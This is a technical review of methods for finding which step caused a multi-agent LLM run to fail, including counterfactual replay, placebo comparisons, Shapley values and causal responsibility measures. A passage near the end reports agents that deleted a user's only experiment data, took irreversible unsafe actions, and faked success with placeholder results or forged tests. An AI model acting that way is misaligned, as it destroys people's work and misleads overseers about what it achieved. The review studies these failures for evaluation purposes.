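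| Search | Continuations | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full schedule | 276 | 28% | 47% |
| Fewer anchors | 230 | 28% | 50% |
| Four continuations per anchor instead of eight | 203 | 16% | 34% |
| No confirmation | 147 | 16% | 34% |
| Start at GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 255 | 27% | 47% |

Using fewer anchors reduces the number of continuations by 17% without reducing accuracy, although the search fails to find a clear drop slightly more often. Leaving out the confirmation reduces the number by almost half, but the search then finds the exact step much less often. That may be acceptable if a person will read the surrounding steps anyway.

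Starting with the step a judge had labelled as the likely cause barely shortened the search. The search tested that step first and accepted it if the success rate fell by at least 25 points, which happened in 40 of 940 repetitions. In nearly all the others, the search had to test nearby steps or run the full schedule, so using the label saved only 21 continuations on average. GPT-6.1 Sol's labels cost just $4.10 for 57 runs, including repeated readings of 20 of them.

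Suspected steps are more useful to an engineer who wants a fix and does not need to know exactly where the run went wrong. Testing one suspected step as in ReplayRCA takes 10 continuations instead of 660, though a reliable result for a single run takes more than 10.

Agreement between models helps decide which suspect to test first. In ReplayRCA, corrections at the step that the other models most often chose gained 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 points for corrections elsewhere. Trying all 13 models' proposals and keeping the best one for each run would have succeeded in 72.3% of continuations, compared with 55.8% for the best single model. Some of that increase is luck, because the best of 13 small samples tends to look better than it is.

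### Using the replay to revise the diagnosis

If the run still fails after a suspect step is corrected, the engineer can use that result to choose another step to test. Ma and colleagues' DoVer treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the result to revise the diagnosis. A language model names a suspect step and writes a correction for that error, and the system replays the run. If the replay succeeds, the model compares it with the failed run before giving its final diagnosis.

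In the refund run, the first diagnosis might be that the payment at step 10 caused the failure. Correcting the payment would make the run succeed, and comparing the two versions would show that they differ in the amount. The model could then trace the amount back to the report at step 5.

REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model on four benchmarks, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls. The search takes little compute because it skips most of the run, but it can miss a cause that the model doesn't flag. Canale and Soulis point out that REFLECT, like the other replay methods they reviewed, does not report a placebo comparison. Without one, the model could treat a lucky recovery as verified evidence for a wrong diagnosis.

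### Predicting effects without replay

*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) describes a method for predicting which steps matter before replaying anything. It represents a run as a network of messages, tool calls and memory entries, with links showing which ones influenced others. A small statistical model then ranks these events using 13 features, such as how central an event is in the network, how new its content is, and how much the agents disagree. This takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

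The model's training data came from real replays, each with one event removed, and recorded how much the outcome and the rest of the run changed. The main score is the share of the events with the largest effects that the method includes in its five selections.

| How the method selects five events | Share found | Replays per run |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45% | 0 |
| By centrality in the network | 65% | 0 |
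| By a simple weighted sum of the features | 73% | 0 |
| By the trained ranking model | 93% | 0 |
| By replaying a selection of candidates | 91% | 11.8 |

The 93% comes from types of run the model had not seen during training. An engineer with hundreds of failures and little money for replay could use such a ranking to choose which steps to test first. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that replay is more accurate for those who can afford enough of it.

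However, removing an event is a different test from correcting it. Without the ticket at step 1 of the refund run, the agents would not know what the customer wanted, so the ticket would rank high even though it contains no mistake. Removing the report at step 5 might make the planning agent ask for it again, which would show little about what a correct report would do.

The training data also limit the result. Most of the runs came from converted question-answering, summarisation and programming datasets, and their replays were deterministic. Real agents behave differently from one replay to the next, so a model trained on their replays would need repeated measurements for every event.

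On Who&When, Cha and colleagues trained a similar model on the experts' labels, using only features in the chat logs. It identified the labelled step in 37% of the short runs and 24% of the long ones, about as often as AgenTracer's trained model, without using a language model. It can suggest candidate steps with little compute, but it picks the wrong step in most runs.

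## Failures with several causes

Testing one correction at a time can mislead when a run contains two mistakes. Two variants of the refund run show how.

In the *skipped-check run*, the shop requires the planning agent to open the current policy before it orders a refund. The research agent wrongly reports 10% at step 5, and the planning agent skips the check at step 6. Either a correct report or the check would have led to the right refund of €60, so the failure required both mistakes.

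In the *wrong-customer run*, the shop has no such rule. The research agent reports 10% at step 5, and at step 8 the executing agent looks up the payment details of another customer with the same name. The run succeeds only if the right customer gets €60, so either mistake alone makes it fail.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the agents repeat every mistake that nobody corrects and make no others.

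### What single corrections show

| What the engineer corrects | Skipped-check run | Wrong-customer run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fails | Fails |
| Only the report | Succeeds | Fails |
| Only the other mistake | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both mistakes | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the skipped-check run, each correction raises the success rate from 0 to 100%, so each mistake looks fully responsible. The two effects add up to 200%, which Shah calls double-counting. In the wrong-customer run, neither correction changes the outcome, so both mistakes look harmless.

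Under the earliest-step rule, the report counts as the cause of the failure in the skipped-check run. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, justifies this rule by treating later repairable steps as consequences of the earliest one. That is true of the €24 payment in the original refund run, which followed from the wrong report. But in the skipped-check run, the planning agent would have skipped its check whatever the report contained. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by reading the corrected continuation. If the later mistake still occurs there but does no harm, it is separate from the earlier one.

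Canale and Soulis accept any correction that works. In their example, an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, and correcting either step earns full credit. They acknowledge that a study of why agents fail would also need labels for the origin of the error.

Chance makes the causes of the wrong-customer failure harder to identify. Suppose the executing agent picks the wrong customer only half the time. Correcting the report at step 5 now raises the success rate from 0 to 50%, because the agent chooses the customer again. Correcting the lookup at step 8 still leaves the rate at 0, because the wrong report is already in the prefix. Testing one correction at a time would therefore identify only the report as a cause, just because it came first.

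### Testing corrections in pairs

Correcting both steps in the same replay distinguishes the wrong-customer run from a run in which neither step matters. The engineer restores the run to the earlier suspect step, corrects it, lets the agents continue to the later one, and corrects that too. The later step may have a different number in the replay, so the engineer should identify it by what happens, such as "the first lookup of payment details".

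A run with $n$ steps has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of steps. A 66-step run has 2,145 pairs, which require 10,725 continuations at five per pair, compared with 330 for single steps. Triples would require 228,800. Testing whether one correction's effect depends on the other requires comparing four groups instead of two. If the outcomes vary about equally in all four, each group must also be twice as large to give the same precision, so the test needs four times as many continuations in total.

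A more detailed outcome check can make many of these tests unnecessary. If the engineer checks the amount and the recipient separately, the results will show that correcting the report in the wrong-customer run fixes the amount. The engineer can then keep that correction and look for the remaining mistake.

Ma and colleagues measure partial progress similarly. A language model extracts up to five milestones from people's written solutions to a task, then judges how many of them a continuation reaches. A diagnosis counts as partially validated if at most one of three continuations succeeds but at least two follow the correction and gain more than 20% of the milestones. This happened in 16 of 234 corrected attempts on web tasks and general-assistant questions. Some of those runs may contain a second mistake, but the test has no placebo, so the progress could also be luck.

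### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint result among the players. Here the players are the mistakes and the result is the failure. The calculation starts with a run that contains no mistakes, adds the mistakes one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes. A mistake's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of adding the mistakes.

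| Order | Skipped-check run | Wrong-customer run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong report added first | Report 0, skipped check 1 | Report 1, wrong customer 0 |
| Wrong report added last | Report 1, skipped check 0 | Report 0, wrong customer 1 |
| Average | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ mistakes, let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the mistakes in $S$ remain and someone corrects all the others. The value for mistake $i$ is

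$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proves that the Shapley value is the only method of dividing blame among agents that has three properties: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each combination of other agents, never falling when those additions grow. The related Banzhaf index gives every combination the same weight. The two methods give the same shares for two contributors, but with more contributors the Banzhaf shares may not add up to the total.

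Shah estimates Shapley values for the steps of a run as follows:

1. Put the steps in a random order.
2. Let the agent redraw every step, and measure how often the run fails.
3. Following the random order, fix one more step at its recorded action each time and measure the failure rate again. Credit the increase to that step.
4. Do the same in the reverse order, then continue with new random orders until the budget runs out, and average the credits.

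The method measures a combination again each time it comes up, because reusing an earlier measurement would make the confidence intervals too narrow. For the twelve-step refund run, ten continuations per combination would require about 130 continuations for each ordering of the steps.

Shah tested the estimator on a simulated three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for the third. They add up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of $1-q^2=0.91$. This total implies that a redrawn step goes wrong with probability $q=0.3$, so the run fails 9% of the time with both steps redrawn, 30% with one of them fixed at its mistake, and always with both fixed. The exact value for each step is therefore

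$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.3-0.09)+(1-0.3)\bigr]=0.455$$

Redrawing one step at a time would give 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one. The earlier step's value includes the effect of redrawing the later step, which is redrawn with it. The two values therefore add up to 1.61, far more than the true total.

The test shows that the estimator works when the causal structure is known and simple. In a real run, holding steps fixed can also assign responsibility to agents that only passed an error on. In the original refund run, step 5 was the report of 10%, step 7 the order to pay €24, and step 10 the payment itself. If a redrawn report is always right and the agents follow instructions, keeping any one of these steps unchanged is enough to cause the failure, even when the other two are redrawn. Each step therefore gets 1/3 of the responsibility, although the executing agent did as it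 was told. The engineer has to decide which steps were mistakes before dividing responsibility among them.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and a dropped match, to show two ways that causes can combine. In one version the fire needs both sources, and in the other either is enough. The legal "but for" test finds no cause in the second version, because the fire would still start if one source were removed. Correcting a single step of a failed run misses the causes for the same reason.

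Halpern and Pearl's original definition solves this by also covering cases where the outcome depends on an event only under altered circumstances. If the executing agent had found the right customer, the outcome would have depended on the report, so the wrong report counts as an actual cause. By the same reasoning, the wrong lookup is also a cause.

Halpern's 2015 version is stricter. A set of mistakes is a cause of the failure if it meets three conditions:

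1. The mistakes and the failure both happened.
2. The run would have succeeded if someone had corrected all these mistakes while certain other facts, possibly none, stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller set of these mistakes meets the second condition.

In the skipped-check run, each mistake is a cause under both versions. In the wrong-customer run, only the pair is a cause under the stricter version, and each mistake is "part of a cause", because that version does not allow an imagined correct lookup.

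Holding facts from the actual run fixed helps when a backup cause would still make the run fail after the first cause is corrected. Suppose the payment tool reduces every refund above €50 to €50. With the report corrected, the planning agent orders €60, the tool pays €50, and the replay still fails. In the actual run, the tool reduced nothing because the order was for only €24. If the replay also keeps the tool from reducing the payment, correcting the report leads to a payment of €60, so the report caused the failure and the limit did not. Preventing such failures still requires changing both the report and the limit.

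Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a number. If at least $k$ other things would have to change before the outcome depends on an event, that event's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one voter could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each voter in the majority has degree 1. In the skipped-check run, the outcome already depends on each mistake, so both have degree 1. In the wrong-customer run, one mistake must be corrected before the outcome depends on the other, so both have degree 1/2.

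Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. If the planning agent thought that reports are wrong 10% of the time, its blame for skipping the check is $0.1\times1+0.9\times0=0.1$. The calculation can instead use what the agent should have known. Chockler and Halpern stress that neither number measures moral responsibility, which also depends on intentions and the available alternatives.

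### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Skipped-check run | Wrong-customer run |
|---|---|---|
| One correction at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | Each mistake is a cause | Only the pair is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The degree of responsibility is more useful for repairs than the Shapley value. In these examples, a degree of 1 means that correcting the mistake is enough, and 1/2 means that the engineer must also correct one other mistake. The Shapley value is the same in both runs, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether one repair is enough.

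The Shapley value is suited to dividing a fixed sum. Suppose different suppliers built the two faulty agents and the failure cost the shop €100. Under Shapley values, each supplier would pay €50. Charging each supplier according to the effect of correcting only its agent's mistake would collect €200 for the skipped-check run and nothing for the wrong-customer run. Using Shapley values assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount and that the order of the mistakes doesn't matter.

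Making more mistakes can also lower an agent's degree of responsibility for each one. If the research agent had given both the wrong percentage and the wrong customer, each mistake would have degree 1/2 instead of 1. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that a measure of responsibility should therefore account for how many causes an agent takes part in and whether the agent can manipulate its own degree.

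Some evidence supports Chockler and Halpern's approach if the aim is to match how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which groups played a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted people's judgments of the players better than a simple counterfactual test did.

All the causal definitions above assume a known outcome for every combination of corrections. When agents sample their output, replay gives only success rates, so an engineer can calculate expected shares but usually can't establish the actual causes of a particular failure.

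### Separating the agents' reactions from the environment

A correction can affect the outcome by changing what the agents do next or by changing the environment directly. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate these two effects. In their main example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. They estimate that the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of using mechanical ventilation.

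| Action at step 10 | Later actions by the clinician and the AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As recorded | 0 |
| Original | As they would have been after the correction | 0.374 |
| Corrected | As they would have been after the correction | 0.82 |

Changing only the later actions adds 0.374, or 45.6% of the total effect. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, passes through the patient's condition.

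In the original refund run, correcting the report changes the outcome only by changing what the agents do afterward. If they acted as though they had read 25%, the customer would get €60 even with the wrong report still in the log. Correcting the payment at step 10 changes the outcome only through the environment, because the later email and the closing of the ticket don't change the ledger.

The middle row of the table matters because correcting the action and keeping all later actions as recorded is not a reliable way to measure the environment's part. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the result of this method and the agents' part do not always add up to the total effect.

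They then use Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect among them, letting some agents react to the correction while the others repeat their recorded actions. They tested this on 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have saved a failed treatment. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%, whereas the Shapley values always add up to the joint effect.

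The split can assign none of the effect to an agent that only gives orders. In a second experiment, a language model directed two agents that carried objects across a grid. When the researchers made one of those agents pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but its share of the effect was zero because it could not act on the grid itself. In the refund run, the executing agent would likewise get the whole effect of a correct report, because making only that agent act as if the report were right produces a €60 payment, while changing only the planning agent's order does not. The split therefore identifies the agent whose actions carry the effect into the environment, which may not be the agent that made the decision.

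Using such a split to assign blame also requires judging what each agent could foresee. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not predict the AI's reactions should carry 73.5% of the blame, a share that excludes the AI's part.

The method estimates what would have happened in one particular run, so it has to infer that run's hidden random draws. It assumes that these draws are independent and satisfy *noise monotonicity*, a condition on how the same draw would have played out in other circumstances. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. They suggest using ranges instead of single numbers, although the shares would then no longer add up exactly. The amount of computation also grows with the number of agents and the length of the run.

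### How common the problem is

Ma and colleagues doubted the labels of 14 runs from Who&When. Nine of these runs contained several attempts at the task, and each attempt may have had its own decisive error. Such a run resembles the skipped-check run because it fails only if every attempt fails, so repairing any one of them may be enough. In five of the 14 runs, including some of those nine, it was unclear which of two agents was responsible. In one run, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

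These doubts affect the scores of models that diagnose failures. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 doubtful ones. The sample is small, however, and all 29 runs come from one agent team answering general-assistant questions.

Shen and colleagues found that 30 of 47 failed coding runs lost their chance of success gradually. They call a failure a "cliff" if one drop in a smoothed prefix-value curve accounts for at least half of the total decline, and "erosion" otherwise. With a weaker agent, 40 of 60 failures were erosion. When they remeasured ten runs without reducing the number of remaining steps, eight kept their classification.

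A single early mistake can cause erosion if it becomes harder to undo with every step, and a cliff can involve more than one mistake. Shen and colleagues divide each drop by the initial chance of success, which gives shares that add up to 1. These shares measure each step's contribution only in the order in which the steps happened, while the Shapley value averages over all orders. In Shah's simulated run, the two equally important steps would produce drops of 0.21 and 0.70, so the run would count as a cliff, with the blame on the later step. In the wrong-customer run, the method would assign the whole drop to the report and none to the wrong lookup.

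The five ReplayRCA failures that none of the 13 models repaired are more likely to have the same structure as the wrong-customer run. Canale and Soulis designed their harder tasks to contain many traps, such as an outdated policy, earlier refunds to deduct, and another customer with the same name, so an agent can easily make two independent mistakes. Alternatively, a single action might have repaired each run, but no model proposed it. Testing the 13 proposals for one run in pairs would take at most 78 combinations, or 390 continuations at five per pair. A pair that succeeded where each of its corrections had failed alone would be evidence of two separate mistakes.

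## What a changed or unchanged outcome shows about cause

In the earlier example with 80 replays of the refund run, 24 of 40 continuations succeed with the correct report and 12 of 40 with the wrong one. A correct report therefore raises this system's chance of success from this point. The 80 continuations don't show whether the problem began at step 5, whether it will happen again, or whether the research agent is to blame, all of which the shop's manager will probably want to know.

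### When the correction helps

Correcting a step can help even if the original step was sensible. Suppose the search at step 4 had returned only the old policy, with no sign that it was out of date. Reporting 10% would then have been reasonable, yet changing the report to 25% would raise the success rate just as much. The replay therefore can't distinguish a research agent that overlooked the current policy from one that never received it.

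*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its definition of a mistake. Annotators read 2,518 runs by agents that write software, operate computers or analyse biological data, and looked for the first mistake in each. A step counts as a mistake only if the agent commits to a decision, the decision is wrong given the evidence available at that point, and it leads the task away from a solution. Two annotators worked independently and mostly agreed on the step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

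In the original refund run, the report at step 5 fits this definition. The research agent had both policies and reported the right figure in one of five attempts, so it had the information it needed. When repeated attempts don't show whether the agent had enough information, an engineer can have other models write the suspect step from the same history. If they all make the same choice, the information was probably inadequate, although the models may also share a weakness.

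The size of the improvement is a poor guide to blame. Changing the payment at step 10 from €24 to €60 would raise the share of continuations that succeed from zero to about 100%. Correcting the report at step 5 raises it by only 30 percentage points, because the planning agent can still make mistakes afterward. Ranking the steps by improvement would therefore put the blame on the executing agent, which only followed its instructions.

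Late corrections did well in ReplayRCA too. Of the 792 valid diagnoses, 117 replaced the last step, and the agent then succeeded 90% of the time. Canale and Soulis point out that these runs were missing a single action at the end, so the figure doesn't show that late corrections work better in general.

### Repair or origin

In the example of an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, Canale and Soulis accept a repair at either step because an operator mainly cares whether a correction works. Scoring repairs against a single labeled root cause would count one of these working repairs as wrong.

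Another argument for their standard is that people looking for the origin of a failure don't always agree on it. Three annotators marked the earliest step worth correcting in each of the 536 failures that Luan and colleagues collected, and all three chose the same step in 74% of them. It can also be unclear how far back to trace a failure. The research agent forwarded an old policy that someone at the shop had failed to delete, and that person may never have been told to delete it.

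However, correcting one run does not repair the system. Issuing the right refund at step 40 helps one customer, but an agent that skips the policy will probably get the refund for the next customer's order wrong too. The correction at step 5 is easier to turn into a general rule, such as requiring the agent to open the policy before it issues any refund. Developers who want to prevent the failure therefore need to look for its origin, though they can use whichever correction works best if they only have to rescue one run.

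It is unclear how much the two standards differ in practice. Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step that most of the other models chose, as a substitute for a human label. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure but eighth on repair. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.43 across all 13 models. This is weak evidence that the standards differ, because the repair ranking is unreliable, as described earlier.

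An early correction leaves more of the task to the agent, which can then repeat its mistake. This may explain a result from a second ReplayRCA experiment, in which five models supervised runs step by step. The supervisor could replace an irreversible action, such as a refund, before the agent took it, but only once per run and without knowing whether the run would fail.

When GPT-6.1 Sol intervened live, it gained 30.6 points over placebo, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same 62 failures after they ended. In 81% of its live interventions, it made the agent read something instead of correcting the pending action. It also often intervened earlier than the step it chose when it had the complete log. Three other models each showed no clear difference between their scores on the two tests, so this may be a weakness of GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, a successful repair after the fact doesn't show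 that a live supervisor would have prevented the failure.

### When the correction does not help

If corrected continuations succeed no more often than uncorrected ones, the suspect step may have been harmless. But the refund run could produce the same result even though the report was wrong:

- The planning agent ignores the new report and uses the 10% it remembers from earlier tickets.
- The correction is too vague, for example "late orders may earn more than 10%".
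- The agents can't complete the task, for instance because the payment tool rejects refunds above €50.
- The executing agent pays the wrong customer, so the run contains a second mistake.

Reading the corrected continuations often shows which explanation is right. If the planning agent doesn't use 25% in its calculation, the correction was too weak or the agent ignored it. If it computes €60 and the run fails later, the engineer can look for the cause of the new failure. If the run still fails after the engineer has corrected every visible mistake, the problem is probably in the tools, the environment or the outcome check.

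One failed correction is also weak evidence against other corrections of the same run. Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose all 62 failures a second time with the same prompt. It chose the same step 74% of the time, and the gain from its correction on an individual run changed by an average of 21 points. Some of that change comes from the small number of continuations, but an engineer should still try more than one correction before ruling out a step.

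### DoVer's verdicts

Ma and colleagues turned these considerations into rules for DoVer. The rules use the outcomes and milestones of the three continuations, along with a language model's judgment of whether the agents followed the correction. DoVer then gives one of four verdicts on the suspected cause. The counts cover 234 corrected attempts at web tasks and general-assistant questions.

| Verdict | Result of the three continuations | Attempts |
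|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two succeed | 49 (21%) |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeed, but at least two follow the correction and make enough progress | 16 (7%) |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and at least two follow the correction without making enough progress | 46 (20%) |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | 123 (53%) |

"Enough progress" means reaching about 20% more of the milestones. The published rules overlap at exactly 20%, or one milestone out of five, so a result of exactly 20% could count as either partially validated or refuted.

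If the agents never carry out the correction, DoVer gives an inconclusive verdict rather than ruling out the step as the cause. The verdict was inconclusive for 67% of attempts on AssistantBench, compared with 29% on the easier GAIA questions. One reason was that the agents lacked necessary tools, such as the scrolling tool mentioned earlier.

A validated diagnosis may still be wrong because the test has no control runs. If the agents recover in 30% of continuations regardless of what happens at the suspect step, a useless correction has a 22% chance of succeeding at least twice in three runs. The two-in-three rule can also miss good corrections. The correct report in the refund run succeeds 60% of the time, so DoVer would validate it in only 65% of tests.

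In one published case, the diagnosis can reasonably be called refuted. The agents had to find the arrival time of a train in Florida. The diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. The correction told the agent to open the file again, which it did, and the run still failed.

In other cases, the verdict is too strong. In the wrong-customer run, DoVer would label the diagnosis that the report was wrong "refuted" unless the milestones gave enough credit for the right amount. That diagnosis is correct, and the run cannot succeed until someone corrects the report. The result shows only that this correction is not enough by itself.

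### Successes that repair nothing

A continuation can also pass the outcome check without solving the problem. In the Chicago snow case that Luan and colleagues report, the agents gave the accepted answer of 30% without the weather records to support it.

That was a full rerun without a correction, but a replay could produce the same kind of success. Telling the agents to "give your best estimate" might make them guess 30% more often. The corrected continuations would then succeed more often than the placebo continuations, even though the agents would still have no data. A placebo doesn't protect against this because the correction does cause the extra successes.

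An agent can also cause damage while reaching a correct result. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three quarters of them irreversible. Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder results or forging a passing test.

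In the refund run, an agent with write access to the ledger could enter €60 without paying the customer. The engineer should therefore read some of the successful continuations to see how the agents reached the result. It also helps to check everything the agents changed. ReplayRCA's outcome check compares all refunds, cancellations, stock changes and required emails with the expected ones. Before the experiments, Canale and Soulis tested this check on 720 generated tasks, and it always passed a script with the right solution and always failed a run that did nothing.

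### Failures by omission

Sometimes an agent fails because it stops too early, so the log contains no harmful action to correct. Naagarajan and Streif describe an airline customer-service agent that looked up a customer's details, then transferred them to a human without changing the reservation. There was no error message, and the agent's closing message was polite.

They call this an omission because the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped. A harmful action makes the task impossible to complete. To tell the two apart, they took the database as it stood after each step of a failed run and applied the correct actions from the benchmark's solution. A step was decisive if, after it, these actions no longer produced the right final database. The figure of 66 decisive steps in 596 failures comes from this test.

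The test shows whether someone with the right solution could still have finished the task. Because it never restarts the agent, it can't show whether this agent would have finished, which is what counterfactual replay tests. An agent might lose almost all chance of recovering long before the goal becomes unreachable.

The share of failures with a decisive step also varied by task and agent. All 596 failures came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, which made a decisive error in 56 of 154 failed airline runs but only 10 of 442 failed retail runs. In a separate comparison on airline tasks, the share was 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0% for Mistral-24B, based on about 30 failures from each model.

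A benchmark that must name a step for every failure needs a convention for omissions. Naagarajan and Streif use the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. As a result, on three of their datasets, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without using the contents of the run. Among the 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best rule based on position alone was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing at 43%. A high score on omissions may therefore show only that a method picks the position where the labels usually are.

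Replay can still test an omission. The engineer replaces the transfer to a human with the next action the task requires, then lets the agent continue. If the agent completes the task, one more action was enough. If it gives up again at the next opportunity, the problem is probably a general tendency to stop early. Changing the agent's instructions or model is then more likely to help than correcting one step.

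Failures other than omissions can also lack a clear turning point. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of the failed runs in their collection had no single decisive mistake. This figure comes from human labels rather than replay, so the annotators may have missed a decisive mistake in some of these runs.

### What the result depends on

A replay result applies to a particular agent, step limit, outcome check and restored state, and changing any of these could change the result. For the refund run, a complete statement would be: "From the state before step 5, with these three agents and this step limit, a correct report raised the share of runs with €60 in the ledger from 30% to 60%."

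The environment can help an agent notice its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, software-engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for agents operating computers. They attribute the difference to feedback such as failing tests, though the tasks also differed in other ways. If the environment restored for a replay leaves out such feedback, a mistake that the original agent could easily have fixed may look decisive.

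The step limit can determine whether a run counts as a failure. In ReplayRCA, 31 first attempts reached the limit, but 26 had already completed the task and had only failed to stop. An engineer who counted those 26 as failures might look for a wrong action where there was none.

The definition of the outcome can have an even larger effect. Naagarajan and Streif tested when a coding agent's changes made a known repair impossible. They counted 7.6% of the failures as unrecoverable when they applied the repair and ran the software's tests, but 52.4% when they only checked whether the original repair file still fitted the changed code.

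### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. The evidence should come from one of two sources:

- continuations from a restored state in which the researchers remove, replace or reattribute the suspected cause, repeated unless the replay is exact
- a cheaper method of diagnosis that researchers have validated with executed interventions, as described earlier

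Researchers who rely on replay should also report a replay certificate suited to their causal question and a control run with the history unchanged. They should show that their check can detect a faulty restoration, for example by deliberately altering a saved state and confirming that the check catches it. A claim without this evidence may still be true, but it should not count as verified by intervention.

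Counting labels in finished logs is not enough to show what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed ActBench, a collection of runs in which attackers plant content to make agents act unsafely. Responses from online services delivered this content in 84.9% of the successful attacks, mostly because the benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack and unsafe behaviour, the researchers found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

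Meeting the standard can take a lot of computation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp outline, but have not carried out, a study of why agents get worse over long runs. It would compare eight versions of the history in each of 288 saved states, with three continuations per version, for a total of 6,912 continuations. Even then, it would detect only differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points or more. Before using a state, the researchers would also have to restore it five times and compare it with a separately executed run.

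A claim about one failure takes much less work. For the refund run, the 80 continuations already provide the comparison with a placebo, and the certificate from the 20 scripted restorations described earlier would need no model calls. Producing the certificate is little extra work for anyone who has already built a replay system, so it is reasonable to expect one in published work. A developer who only wants a working fix can skip the certificate and test the fix on new tasks instead.

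A team that can't safely restore its system can meet the standard only with a diagnostic method that others have validated on similar failures, and such methods are rare. The standard also covers only causation, so even a perfectly restored run can't show whether the research agent was at fault or how often customers will encounter the same problem.

### The evidence each claim needs

A developer needs new runs to find out how often a failure recurs, because replay keeps the beginning of the old run fixed. The research agent in the refund run usually reports the old policy, so the same ticket would probably go wrong again. How often other tickets fail this way depends on how many of them involve an outdated policy. To show that a repair prevents the failure, the developer must run the changed system on tickets that weren't used to find the repair.

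| Claim | Evidence needed | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is repairable here | Corrected continuations succeed more often than placebo continuations from the same state, by more than chance explains, and the successes are genuine | The correct report succeeds in 24 of 40 continuations, the original in 12 of 40 |
| The failure began here | The step introduced the error, no earlier mistake led to it, and the later errors that followed from it disappear after the correction | Steps 1 to 4 contain no agent mistake, and the planning agent computes €60 once it reads 25% |
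| This agent is at fault | The step was the agent's responsibility and was wrong on the information it had, and a competent agent could have done better with the same information | The research agent had both policies and reports the right one in one attempt out of five |
| The failure will recur | The unchanged system fails in the same way in repeated full runs of this task and similar ones | The wrong report recurs in four of five attempts on this ticket, but nobody has tested other tickets |
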